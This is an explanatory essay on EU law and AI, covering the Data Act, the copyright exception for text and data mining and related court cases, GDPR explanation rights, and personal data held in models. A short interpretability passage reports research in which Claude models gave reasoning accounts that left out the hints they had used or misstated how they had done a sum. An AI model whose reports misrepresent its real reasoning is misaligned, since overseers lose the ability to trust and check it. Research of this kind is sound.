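Manufacturers can already refuse to hand over trade secrets in exceptional cases if they can show that serious economic damage is highly likely. In November 2025 the Commission proposed another ground for refusal in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Manufacturers could also refuse if there was a high risk that a trade secret would end up with companies in countries where the law protects it poorly. If a farmer's feed adviser belonged to a group based in such a country, for example, the farmer might not be able to send it certain technical readings.

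Governments disagreed about how far to protect trade secrets. Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Portugal and Austria wanted stronger protection, according to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*. In comments published by the Council of the EU, Czechia objected that the text under discussion in June would make refusals widely available and undermine the Data Act's main principles. The Council presidency had asked governments that month, in the Council's *Guidance for further work* (2026), whether the text still balanced trade secrets against the need for good data for AI and research.

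In Parliament, Brando Benifei, rapporteur for the Legal Affairs Committee's opinion, proposed deleting the new ground for refusal. The draft opinion (European Parliament, 2026) treats refusal as a last resort after technical and contractual safeguards. Simmons & Simmons point out that the two committees in charge of the file did not address trade secrets in their own draft report, which makes the outcome hard to predict.

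Another amendment would reduce public bodies' access to data from connected devices. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus package proposes amendments to Data Act* describes rules that would allow access almost only in public emergencies. If the amendment passes, little will remain of the Commission's 2017 suggestion that statisticians and traffic planners could use companies' data for the general interest.

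None of this is law yet. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Parliament should have its own position in February, and that the final negotiations can begin only after that.

### What general-purpose models needed instead

The Commission was right in 2017 that access to "large and diverse datasets" would matter a great deal, but wrong about where those datasets would come from. Language models learned mainly from web pages, books and computer code, and image generators from captioned pictures that people had posted online. Milk yields and engine temperatures would have been of little use to OpenAI. Its developers did not need access to manufacturers' data, since much of what they wanted was on the public web. People had written most of it, so the legal dispute that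 followed was about copying published works, not machine data.

A data producer's right would therefore probably have had little effect on the companies that built these models. It would have burdened European industry and researchers, who do use sensor data. On this question, critics had the better argument at the time, and the Commission followed their advice within a few years.

Machine data may matter more for robots. Text about gripping a cup does not record how much force each finger uses. Developers now pay people to operate robots by remote control to record examples, and machines at work in factories and on farms could supply many more. Under the Data Act, a developer would have to get these data through the machines' users. The Act also bans using the data to build competing products. If a general-purpose robot learned to milk cows partly from a milking robot's data, the milking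 robot's manufacturer could argue that the general-purpose robot was a competing product.

The 2017 question of whether to create an ownership right in machine-generated data has also returned for the output of AI models. Developers can train a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. OpenAI's terms of service forbid using the answers to build competing models, but a contract binds only those who accept it. If a user posts a million answers online, a developer who collects them may never have agreed to the terms. This is close to the situation in which Kerber thought an exclusive right might be worth considering.

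In 2017 the Commission defined machine-generated data as data that computer processes create "without the direct intervention of a human". This might have covered a chatbot's answers, though a court could have decided that typing a question is direct intervention. If so covered, the answers would have belonged to the owner or long-term user of the device, which could have meant the company that owns the data centre rather than the chatbot's developer or the person who asked the question.

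## The copyright exception for text and data mining

While the idea of a data producer's right was fading, the EU was negotiating a copyright reform that turned out to matter far more for AI. Directive 2019/790, adopted in April 2019, contains two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 3 covers research organisations, and Article 4 covers anyone, unless the copyright owner opts out. Virtually all developers of generative AI rely on Article 4 as their main legal basis in the EU, according to the law firm REVERA's *EU Court to Consider Lawfulness of AI Training on Copyrighted Works*.

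### How a second exception got into the directive

A cancer researcher might want a program to search 100,000 journal articles for proteins mentioned alongside a certain tumour. The program has to copy the articles first, and copying normally needs the rightholder's permission. In 2016 a university whose subscription let its staff read all those articles could still need a separate licence to search them with a program.

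The Commission's proposal of September 2016 dealt with that problem, so its exception covered only universities and similar research bodies. Officials had also considered including companies but decided against it, partly because publishers were selling mining licences to businesses such as drug makers.

Libraries, start-ups and technology companies wanted a broader exception. In a study for Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, Christophe Geiger and two other copyright scholars also recommended extending it to anyone with lawful access. In May 2018 national governments added a second exception that each country could choose to adopt, and the final negotiations made it compulsory.

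Under Article 3, research organisations, libraries and museums may mine works for scientific research, and a publisher cannot forbid this by contract. Article 4 lets anyone mine for any purpose, including commercial ones, and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. Rightholders can opt out of Article 4, but for material on the web they must do so in a machine-readable way.

Recital 18 of the directive mentions uses outside laboratories, including government services, complex business decisions and "the development of new applications or technologies". The directive doesn't mention AI, but in April 2018 the European Alliance for Research Excellence, a coalition of research and technology organisations, lobbied the Commission for broader mining rules, arguing that European AI needed them. The usual examples of mining were still kinds of analysis, such as following medical research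 or spotting market trends, and did not include mining songs to write new ones.

Few people outside these groups noticed Article 4. The public fight was over Article 11, which gave press publishers a right over online uses of their articles, and Article 13, which made platforms such as YouTube responsible for what users upload. Critics expected Article 13 to force platforms to install upload filters. About five million people signed a petition against it, the German Wikipedia shut down for a day in protest, and tens of thousands marched. On 26 March 2019 MEPs voted 317 to 312 against considering amendments, which could have removed Article 13, and then passed the directive by 348 votes to 274.

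Negotiators had settled the final text on 13 February 2019. OpenAI announced GPT-2 the next day.

### Four points at which training may copy a work

Training usually involves copying content into a dataset, formatting it and processing it (Verfassungsblog, 2025). The finished model and its answers can also raise copyright questions, for example for a poet who has put a poem on her own website.

1. **Collection.** A crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, downloads the poem and stores it with billions of other pages. This is the clearest case for Article 4, provided the poet has not opted out. If the developer took the poem from a pirated e-book instead, the access would not be lawful and the exception would not apply.
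2. **Training.** Software cuts the text into short pieces and loads them into the memory of the chips, which makes more copies. The model predicts each next piece, and the software adjusts its parameters to reduce the errors. The directive defines mining as automated analysis that generates information such as "patterns, trends and correlations". The adjusted parameters arguably are patterns of that kind. But one can also argue that the developer has no interest in information about poems and simply wants a machine that writes.
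3. **Memorised text.** A model that has processed the poem once will rarely be able to reproduce it. If the poem is famous and appears on a thousand sites, it may come out almost word for word. Nobody can open the model and find a file with the poem in it, so lawyers disagree about whether the model contains a copy.
4. **Output.** If a user asks for the poem and the chatbot displays it, that is a new copy, and the chatbot may also be making the poem available to the public. Article 4 is of little use to the developer here, because it allows copies made for mining, not publication.

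### Opting out

The usual way to opt out is robots.txt, a file that website owners have used since 1994 to tell crawlers which pages to avoid. It worked tolerably for search engines, which most site owners wanted to let in anyway, but it is poorly suited to copyright.

A robots.txt file applies to a website, not to a work, so if a fan posts a poem on a forum, only the forum's owner can edit the file that covers it. The file also usually lists crawlers by name, so the poet has to know the names. OpenAI published the name of its training crawler in August 2023, nine months after it released ChatGPT. A Dutch publisher had excluded several AI companies' crawlers by name, and in 2024 an Amsterdam court held that this did not reserve its rights against a media-monitoring firm that was not on the list.

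An opt-out also comes too late for models already trained on a work, since developers do not normally retrain a model to remove one poem. Compliance is hard to check from outside, because a poet can see at most which crawlers visited her own site.

Creative Commons, which publishes the well-known free licences, told the Commission in October that there was no agreed standard for opt-outs and that crawlers ignored existing tools. Its submission, *Key Issues* (2026), adds that developers find it hard to learn who owns a work and whether they have objected. It proposes a standard and an EU registry of opt-outs. Developers have some reason to want this too, because lawyers cannot check each of the billions of pages a crawler visits. According to Cornelißen's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect a common robots.txt signal against AI training.

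### The rulings from Hamburg and Munich

The first German case concerned an opt-out written in ordinary language. In 2021 LAION, a non-profit association, downloaded a photograph by Robert Kneschke from a picture agency's website to check whether the image matched its caption. It then added the image's link and caption to a public dataset covering almost six billion pictures. The agency's terms of use prohibited automated programs.

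In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION under the German version of Article 3, because building a free dataset was a step towards scientific research. The judges did not need to rule on Article 4, but suggested that a ban in ordinary language might count as machine-readable now that software can understand it. The appeal court also ruled for LAION in December 2025, applying both articles. It judged the ban by the technology of 2021 and found that Kneschke had not shown that software could reliably interpret it at the time.

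On that reasoning, the same sentence could be a valid opt-out today because language models can read it. That would help rightholders, but only against future copying. The rulings also leave a gap that troubles photographers. LAION was entitled to the research exception, and Stability AI then used LAION's data to train its commercial image generator. But a company that does this has to make its own copies of the pictures, and it needs Article 4 to cover them.

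In a Munich case about memorised text, GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics that ChatGPT gave largely word for word in reply to simple questions. OpenAI argued that its models store patterns from the whole training set, not particular texts, and that users were responsible for the output, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). It also argued that the mining exception would cover any infringement.

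On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court accepted that the exception covers copying to create a training dataset, but not the lyrics that remained in the model. The judges looked at the probabilities the model gave to each next word of a lyric, which were often close to 100%, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. In their view, a lasting copy inside a model does not serve the mining that the exception protects. They ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, disclose the revenue it had earned from them and pay damages.

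The judgment is not final, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. Jakub Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* (2025) that courts have mistaken training for copying. A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London ruled in a case brought by the picture agency Getty Images that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures. The two rulings are partly compatible, since the Munich judges had seen the model output whole verses. A sensible rule might treat a model as containing a copy only of what a simple request can extract.

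Expert opinion outside the courts is moving in the same direction as the Munich court on memorisation. An expert group of the Danish culture ministry found, in the words of Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law*, that the exceptions "were never designed for large-scale, irreversible memorisation".

### Dolphins in Lake Balaton

The Munich court saw no need to ask the EU's Court of Justice how to read the directive. A court in Budapest did. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, had sued Google over the chatbot Gemini. One of its sites reported in July 2023 that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to Lake Balaton. Somebody asked Gemini for a summary, and Gemini described a pool 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep, holding 1,000 cubic metres of water. None of this was in the article, as Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, explains.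 (A pool of that size would hold 1,875.)

On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the Court, gave his opinion. He advised the judges not to answer the two questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles and the publisher relied only on the press publishers' right, which covers online uses. He gave his view on training anyway. *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarises his view that Article 4, as a rule, allows developers to train language models on protected works. The judges have only begun their deliberations, and they often follow such opinions but don't have to.

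Cornelißen sets out the conditions Szpunar attached. Developers may not use obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or get round technical barriers. In the United States, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion for downloading pirated books, although a judge had found the training itself lawful. Szpunar also accepts robots.txt as a valid opt-out, as well as terms of use if current crawlers can reliably interpret them. This is close to the Hamburg judges' view. His remarks on training carry less weight than the rest of the opinion. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he reserves the right to refine his views on the hypothetical questions in later cases.

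Most of his advice concerns articles that a chatbot fetches from the web while it answers. Anyone is free to repeat facts, but the chatbot's provider may infringe the publisher's right if the chatbot gets past a paywall or a block on scraping, or if the answer follows the article's wording so closely that readers no longer need the original. The dolphin summary seems harmless by that test, since the chatbot invented the swimming pool and copied little from the article.

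The Court may therefore decide its first generative AI case on the press publishers' right, one of the two provisions people fought over in 2019, and leave Article 4 for a later case.

Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, finds a weakness in Szpunar's economic reasoning. Szpunar thinks publishers can bargain with chatbot companies because they can block them. But Szpunar also acknowledges that Google's search engine and chatbot use the same bots, so a publisher that blocks the chatbot may also disappear from search results. Schrepel points out that the chatbot can use another newspaper, while the publisher loses most of its readers.

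### The AI Act's copyright duty

Copyright is territorial, and most developers train in data centres outside the EU. In London, Getty had to drop its main claim because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. The AI Act tries to get around this limit by regulating the product. Under Article 53(1)(c), a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and must identify and respect opt-outs under Article 4 of the copyright directive. According to a recital in the Act's preamble, this applies wherever the company did the training. It is doubtful whether a recital can extend copyright that far, but the Commission can fine a company for lacking a policy without deciding that question.

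The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to these duties published in July 2025, has a chapter on copyright policies. Companies that sign the chapter promise to obey robots.txt, avoid known piracy sites, reduce the risk that their models reproduce protected works, and give rightholders a contact for complaints. Meta refused to sign the Code and xAI signed only its safety chapter, but both must still comply with the AI Act.

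Developers must also publish a summary of their training data. Szpunar sees this as a way for rightholders to check whether a company has respected their opt-outs. That will work for a large newspaper, but under the Commission's template, big companies have to list only the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content, so a poet's site will probably not be there.

### The case for each side

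Rightholders argue that the legislators of 2019 accepted mining because it does not compete with the works it analyses. A researcher who mines song lyrics publishes a paper about songs, whereas a company that trains on them sells a service that writes songs and may take customers from the people whose work it used. Under the three-step test in international copyright law, exceptions must be limited to special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work and must not unreasonably harm its owner. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) uses this test to argue that the exception does not fit generative AI. Rightholders can also cite the licences that companies such as OpenAI have bought from newspapers as evidence that a market exists.

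Developers reply that copyright has never protected facts, style or the statistics of a language, and that these are what a model mostly learns. They add that the definition of mining literally covers training. Legislators knew about ChatGPT when they passed the AI Act in 2024 and still told developers to respect Article 4 opt-outs, which would make little sense if Article 4 did not apply to training. Developers also argue that nobody could negotiate licences with the owners of billions of pages. If licences were required, they say, the richest companies would buy the archives of large publishers, and neither poets nor new European competitors would benefit much. Mezei, Kretschmer and other members of the European Copyright Society share some of this concern. Their *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* (2026) warns that a rash judgment could push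 Europe towards an economy of licences.

According to Schrepel, Szpunar accepts that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce its revenue, but also that individual licences would be costly to arrange. Szpunar concludes that training passes the three-step test.

Under the present wording, developers have the better legal argument, at least for collection and training. Whether the wording is fair is a separate question. On 10 March 2026, MEPs voted 460 to 71, with 88 abstentions, for a resolution that calls the directive's application to AI training ambiguous and asks for an additional legal framework on licensing, according to the European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*. The songwriters' and composers' alliance ECSA (2026) welcomed the result of a "long-overdue, democratic debate".

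The rapporteur was Axel Voss, who had also steered the 2019 directive through Parliament. He told the Guardian in 2025 that legislators had never meant the mining exception to let the world's largest companies harvest creative work on this scale. His account is useful, but he gave it six years later while campaigning for new rules, and the wording of recital 18 is broader than he described.

The Commission has been less eager. Its vice-president Henna Virkkunen insists that the exception covers AI training, according to the think tank CEPA. In September 2026 the Commission nevertheless opened a consultation on copyright and AI (The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026)). Two weeks after the consultation closed, Germany and ten other member states called for new rules (Euronews' *‘Time for action’* (2026)).

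### Luck, good drafting or an oversight

The directive's definition of mining has aged better than the robotics resolution's definition of a smart robot, which required a physical body. The copyright negotiators defined mining by what the software does, so their definition still applied after the software changed completely.

The outcome was also partly luck. If the second exception, Article 4, had stayed optional, as governments first wanted, AI training might now be legal in some member states and not in others. MEPs might also have deleted Article 4 if it had faced a campaign like the one against Article 13.

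The definition of text and data mining was neutral about technology, but the compromise in Article 4 was fair only as long as mining a work did little harm to its market. The opt-out was the main protection if that changed, and the negotiators left it unfinished. They required it to be machine-readable but did not specify a format, a register or anyone responsible for creating one.

It is harder to say whether they should have foreseen the harm, though there were public signs of it. In 2017 the American legal scholar Benjamin Sobel warned that programs trained on creative works might replace the people who made those works. In October 2018 Christie's sold a portrait generated by a program trained on some 15,000 older paintings, for $432,500. A careful official could have asked what would happen if mining software were used to make art. Still, the portrait was a curiosity and GPT-2 wrote poor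 summaries, so it would be harsh to blame anyone for not planning for such programs.

The unfinished opt-out is easier to criticise, because the negotiators could have seen the problem without knowing anything about AI. They gave every author in Europe the right to refuse text and data mining, but the only widely used tool for doing so was robots.txt, a 25-year-old type of file that most authors could not edit.

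## Data protection law and the right to an explanation

A web page that a crawler copies for AI training may contain names, birthdays and addresses. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects these, but copyright does not. Yet when the GDPR began to apply in May 2018, the debate about AI mostly concerned whether people could find out why a computer had refused them a loan or a job.

### Article 22 and "the logic involved"

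Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An online lender that rejects applications without anyone looking at them makes such decisions. It may do so only if the contract requires it, a law authorises it or the applicant has explicitly consented. If the lender relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the applicant ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

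Articles 13 to 15 also require an organisation that makes such decisions to tell people so, and to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require it to volunteer this information, usually around the time it collects the data. Under Article 15, people can ask for the information at any time.

None of these articles contains the word "explanation". Recital 71, in the preamble, mentions a right to an explanation of the decision, but recitals only help courts interpret a law and create no duties of their own.

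### The dispute of 2016–2018

A short workshop paper for computer scientists popularized the idea of a right to explanation. In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) wrote that the GDPR would "effectively create" such a right. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how the inputs relate to the prediction, so that one could tell, for example, whether a model was less likely to recommend loans to minority applicants. They also doubted that anyone could explain a large neural network in this way.

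A year later Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that the GDPR contained only a limited "right to be informed". They distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and explaining one particular decision. A credit agency can tell people what kinds of data it uses before it scores them, but it can explain why one woman got her score only afterwards. Since Articles 13 and 14 apply before any decision, they can only require the general kind of explanation. Article 15 has no such time limit, but it uses the same words, including "envisaged consequences", which suggests consequences that are still to come.

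Wachter and colleagues concluded from the GDPR negotiations that legislators had left out a right to an explanation on purpose. In 2013 Parliament had proposed a binding right to an explanation of the decision, but the Council preferred to mention it in a non-binding recital, and the final text followed the Council.

Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, thought this distinction between system and decision did not work. Most machine-learning models always give the same output for the same input, so someone who fully understands the model and knows the applicant's data also knows why the model rejected her. A list of data types with no indication of their importance would hardly be "meaningful". Selbst and Powles read Articles 13 to 15 as a right to explanation, whatever one calls it. Their practical test was whether a person without technical training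 can use the information to exercise her rights, for example by working out whether she has a claim for discrimination.

Data protection authorities took a middle position. Their guidance, which Oxford Law Blogs (2018) quotes, told companies to find simple ways to tell people the rationale or criteria behind a decision, without necessarily disclosing the full algorithm.

Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, doubted that the right would be useful. They feared a "transparency fallacy", in which people receive explanations that do not help them. They pointed out that data protection gives rights to individuals, while algorithms mostly do harm by how they treat groups. In a simulation by Goodman and Flaxman, for example, every applicant has a 95% chance of repaying a loan, but the lender approves people only when it is confident that their chance exceeds 90%. When non-white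 applicants make up less than 30% of a sample of 500, the lender has too little data to be confident about them and rejects them all. It could truthfully tell a rejected applicant that it was too unsure about her, without revealing that it had rejected every non-white applicant.

Edwards and Veale preferred tools that do not depend on individual complaints, such as compulsory risk assessments before a system is used and independent bodies that check whole systems for bias. In a follow-up, *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they accepted that explanations were more feasible than many people thought, but feared that this would only strengthen the false impression that people had a remedy.

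### Two credit scores before the Court of Justice

The EU's Court of Justice settled much of the dispute in two cases about credit scoring. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, estimates how likely people are to pay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman who had been unable to get a loan asked SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA told her the number and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

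The same argument had succeeded in the 2014 case about SCHUFA's secret formula, when Germany's Federal Court of Justice found no automated decision because SCHUFA's software only prepared the evidence and a human decided. Wachter and colleagues had warned that this reasoning let companies avoid the rules by giving a human a nominal role. In credit scoring, the loophole left applicants with nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender did not know how the agency had calculated the score, and the agency had not made the decision.

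The Court of Justice closed most of this loophole on 7 December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It also read Article 22 as a general ban with exceptions, which protects people even if they do not object. Wachter and colleagues had pointed out that the wording could be read either as a ban or as a right to object.

The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, had rated her creditworthiness as too low. The agency refused to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the rating, citing trade secrets.

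On 27 February 2025 the Court ruled that Article 15 offers "a genuine right to an explanation". The agency had to describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Sending her a complicated formula would not be enough. If the agency claimed that the information was a trade secret, it had to show the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the two sides' interests.

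The judges suggested it might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. For example, the agency might say, "If your income had been €200 a month higher, you would have passed." Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and the computer scientist Chris Russell had proposed it for the GDPR in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), because it does not require anyone to explain a model's internal logic.

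Selbst and Powles came closest to predicting the law. The Court found the right in Article 15, where they had placed it, and judged explanations by whether people can use them to contest a decision. Goodman and Flaxman correctly said that the right existed but gave little argument for it. Wachter and colleagues were wrong about Article 15, though their alternative to explaining a model's internal workings is now one way to comply with it.

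The cases also support Edwards and Veale's view that individual rights place a heavy burden on people. A dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract went through the data protection authority, two Austrian courts and the EU's highest court, and the woman won an explanation but not the contract. Other people can now rely on the ruling, but few would have pursued the case that far.

In 2016 and 2017 the scholars worried mainly about neural networks that nobody understands. Credit agencies, however, have often used much simpler formulas, which multiply each factor by a weight and add up the results. In both credit-scoring cases the company could have explained its score but preferred not to.

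### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act of 2024 adds an explicit right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk AI systems in listed areas such as hiring, education and credit. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it matters most for decisions that a human makes with a system's help.

| | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
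| Which decisions | Solely automated ones, including scores that a lender relies on heavily | Also those made by a human on the basis of the system's output |
| Who must explain | Whoever is responsible for processing the data, such as the credit agency | Whoever uses the system, such as the bank |
| What they must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
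| When the right applies | The decision has legal or similarly significant effects | The same, and the person thinks it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights |

If a bank employee rejects a loan after genuinely weighing an AI system's recommendation alongside other documents, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, but Article 86 of the AI Act does. The bank would have to explain what the system recommended and what other factors led to the rejection. It may not know why the system made its recommendation, and Article 86 does not clearly oblige it to find out.

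The right to an explanation in Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendments described in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) postpone the main rules on high-risk systems, including the article that defines which systems are high-risk, so it is debatable whether anyone can use the right before those rules apply.

### Paragraph 12 and the inside of a language model

The European Parliament had asked for much more in 2017. In paragraph 12 of its robotics resolution, it said that it should always be possible to supply the rationale behind any AI-assisted decision with a substantial impact on people's lives, and that it must always be possible to reduce a system's computations to "a form comprehensible by humans". It also wanted advanced robots to carry a "black box" recording every transaction and the logic behind their decisions. The High-Level Expert Group later adopted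 a softer idea, explicability, as an ethical principle.

The demand about rationale is close to what the Court of Justice now requires of credit agencies. The demand about computations is far more ambitious. A language model does billions of multiplications to produce each word, and listing them would not explain the result, even though anyone can check a single one. To meet the demand usefully, researchers would have to translate the whole calculation into concepts that people understand.

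Interpretability research tries to do this by identifying what the parts of a network represent and how they influence one another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another computed that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Its explanation was plausible but did not match the process the researchers had found.

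That was a success, but the method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then it captured only part of the computation, and analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours of human work. Researchers have since become better at identifying what individual parts of a network do, but this still falls far short of explaining how those parts combined to reject one job applicant. No one can promise such an explanation for every decision.

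Developers cannot solve the problem just by having a model write down its reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers put hints at the answer into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. The recorder MEPs wanted could easily log an AI agent's actions, such as the emails it sends, but its record of the agent's logic may be incomplete or misleading.

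Counterfactual tests still work to some extent. Suppose an employer uses a language model to screen CVs, and the model rejects a woman with a two-year career break. The employer can run the same CV without the break and see whether the result changes. One run proves little, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and may give different answers to the same question. The employer would need to run each version perhaps 100 times. If the model rejected the original CV 70 times and the altered one 20 times, the break clearly mattered. Selbst and Powles knew of no system at the time that gave different answers to the same input, but thought one might come.

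A credit score uses a fixed list of factors that testers can vary, but a CV is free text, and a name, a hobby or the writing style might affect the model's output. Tests can give good evidence about a suspected cause, but they are poor evidence that no other cause exists, because they cover only the influences someone thinks to check.

MEPs could have known in 2017 that "always" in paragraph 12 was too strong, since Goodman and Flaxman had already asked what hope there was of explaining the weights in a complex neural network. Read strictly, the paragraph would have ruled out nearly every AI system in use today. Selbst and Powles accepted that kind of result in principle, because a law may forbid technology that cannot meet its requirements. That position is reasonable for decisions about prison or welfare benefits but makes little sense for a program that suggests film titles, and paragraph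 12 applied its demand about computations to AI in general.

### Personal data inside the models

The dispute over explanations was about the personal data fed into a finished system and the decisions it produced. General-purpose models raised a question about an earlier stage, whether developers may train on the personal data of millions of people who have never heard of them.

MEPs thought about privacy mainly in terms of devices. They worried about appliances exchanging data without human intervention, and about robots in private homes that could "extract and send personal and sensitive data". Home robots and smart speakers raise this problem, but much of the personal data used to develop language models came from the public web.

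Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018) came closer to anticipating the later problem in *Algorithms that remember*, where they explained that attackers can sometimes recover training data from a finished model. Researchers had reconstructed faces from a face-recognition system so well that trained crowdworkers could pick the person out of a line-up with 95% accuracy. Others had shown that models could memorise sensitive strings of text exactly.

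Veale and colleagues compared models that leak their training data to pseudonymised data. If a hospital replaces its patients' names with numbers but keeps the key, the records remain personal data because someone can reconnect them to the patients. By analogy, such a model may itself be personal data, and people might then have the right to see or erase what it holds about them. Veale and colleagues added that they knew of no documented attack outside research. In November 2023 researchers reported that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat the word "poem" forever, eventually began to print memorised text, including a real person's contact details.

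On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It objected that OpenAI had not informed people about its data collection, had no legal basis for collecting masses of personal data for training and did not check users' ages. It also objected that ChatGPT could give false information about people. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.

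In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. The authority's 2023 order had more practical effect than the fine, because OpenAI changed ChatGPT to get it back online in Italy.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, tried to agree on a common approach in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. Under the opinion, a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting people's data from it, or of obtaining them through ordinary questions, is insignificant, so some models may count as personal data and others may not. This is close to Veale and colleagues' argument. A few months earlier, Hamburg's data protection authority had taken the opposite view, that a language model as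 such stores no personal data.

The Board also accepted that developers may be able to train without consent on the basis of a "legitimate interest". They must have a lawful purpose, must need the data for it, and must check that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. That check takes into account what people could reasonably expect. A person who posts on a public forum may expect strangers to read the post, but perhaps not expect a company to train a chatbot on it. In May 2025 a Cologne court relied on this basis in a preliminary ruling that let Meta train on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts.

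If a developer trained a model unlawfully, the Board said authorities could take a range of measures, up to ordering the developer to delete the model. A company that uses someone else's model should suitably check how the developer trained it. This is hard for a small business that subscribes to a chatbot, because developers publish little about their training data.

### When a chatbot invents a person's past

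The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and lets people have mistakes corrected. In a database, a clerk can find a wrong birthday and change it. A language model has no such entry to change, because it produces a birthday by predicting which numbers are likely to follow the preceding words, and it may give a different one next time.

In April 2024 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT repeatedly gave made-up dates of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block information about the person but could not correct the date.

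A second complaint, in March 2025, concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had asked ChatGPT about himself. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence. He had committed no crime, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. noyb argued that, apart from any defamation, the answer breached the duty of accuracy, and that a small notice about possible mistakes did not remedy the breach.

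noyb has a strong point, because the GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable person, whether true or false. The remedy is harder to find. A developer can filter answers that mention Holmen, but a filter does not show what the model underneath would produce. It could also hide true information about other people with the same name. Letting the chatbot search the web before answering helps with people who appear in reliable sources, though less with private individuals.

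Scholars writing from 2016 to 2018 could not have described these cases in detail, but in 2018 Veale and colleagues asked how rights designed for records would apply to models. Policymakers could have taken up that question without predicting chatbots.

### The proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, whose changes to the Data Act are also under negotiation. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, reports that the Commission expects the package to save €5 billion by 2029. The proposals most relevant to AI were these:

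- **Training.** The law would state that developing and running AI can be a legitimate interest, and would tolerate some sensitive data, such as health details, that remain in training sets despite efforts to remove them.
- **Personal data.** Information would not count as personal data for a company that has no realistic means of identifying the person, even if another company could.
- **Automated decisions.** A company could rely on the contract exception in Article 22 even if a human could have made the same decision.
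- **Access requests.** Organisations could refuse requests, or charge for them, if people use the right for purposes other than protecting their data.

None of this is law yet. National governments kept the existing definition of personal data in their October 2026 position and added wording on pseudonyms, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The governments still want to make AI training easier. The Irish minister Helen McEntee said the agreement maintained "high standards for data privacy", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), but *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* describes it as weakening data protection.

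Parliament is still debating its position. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analyses more than 1,000 of MEPs' proposed amendments to the GDPR and online privacy rules, and grades the MEPs by how well they protect privacy. noyb campaigns against much of the package, so its grades reflect its own view of what protection requires.

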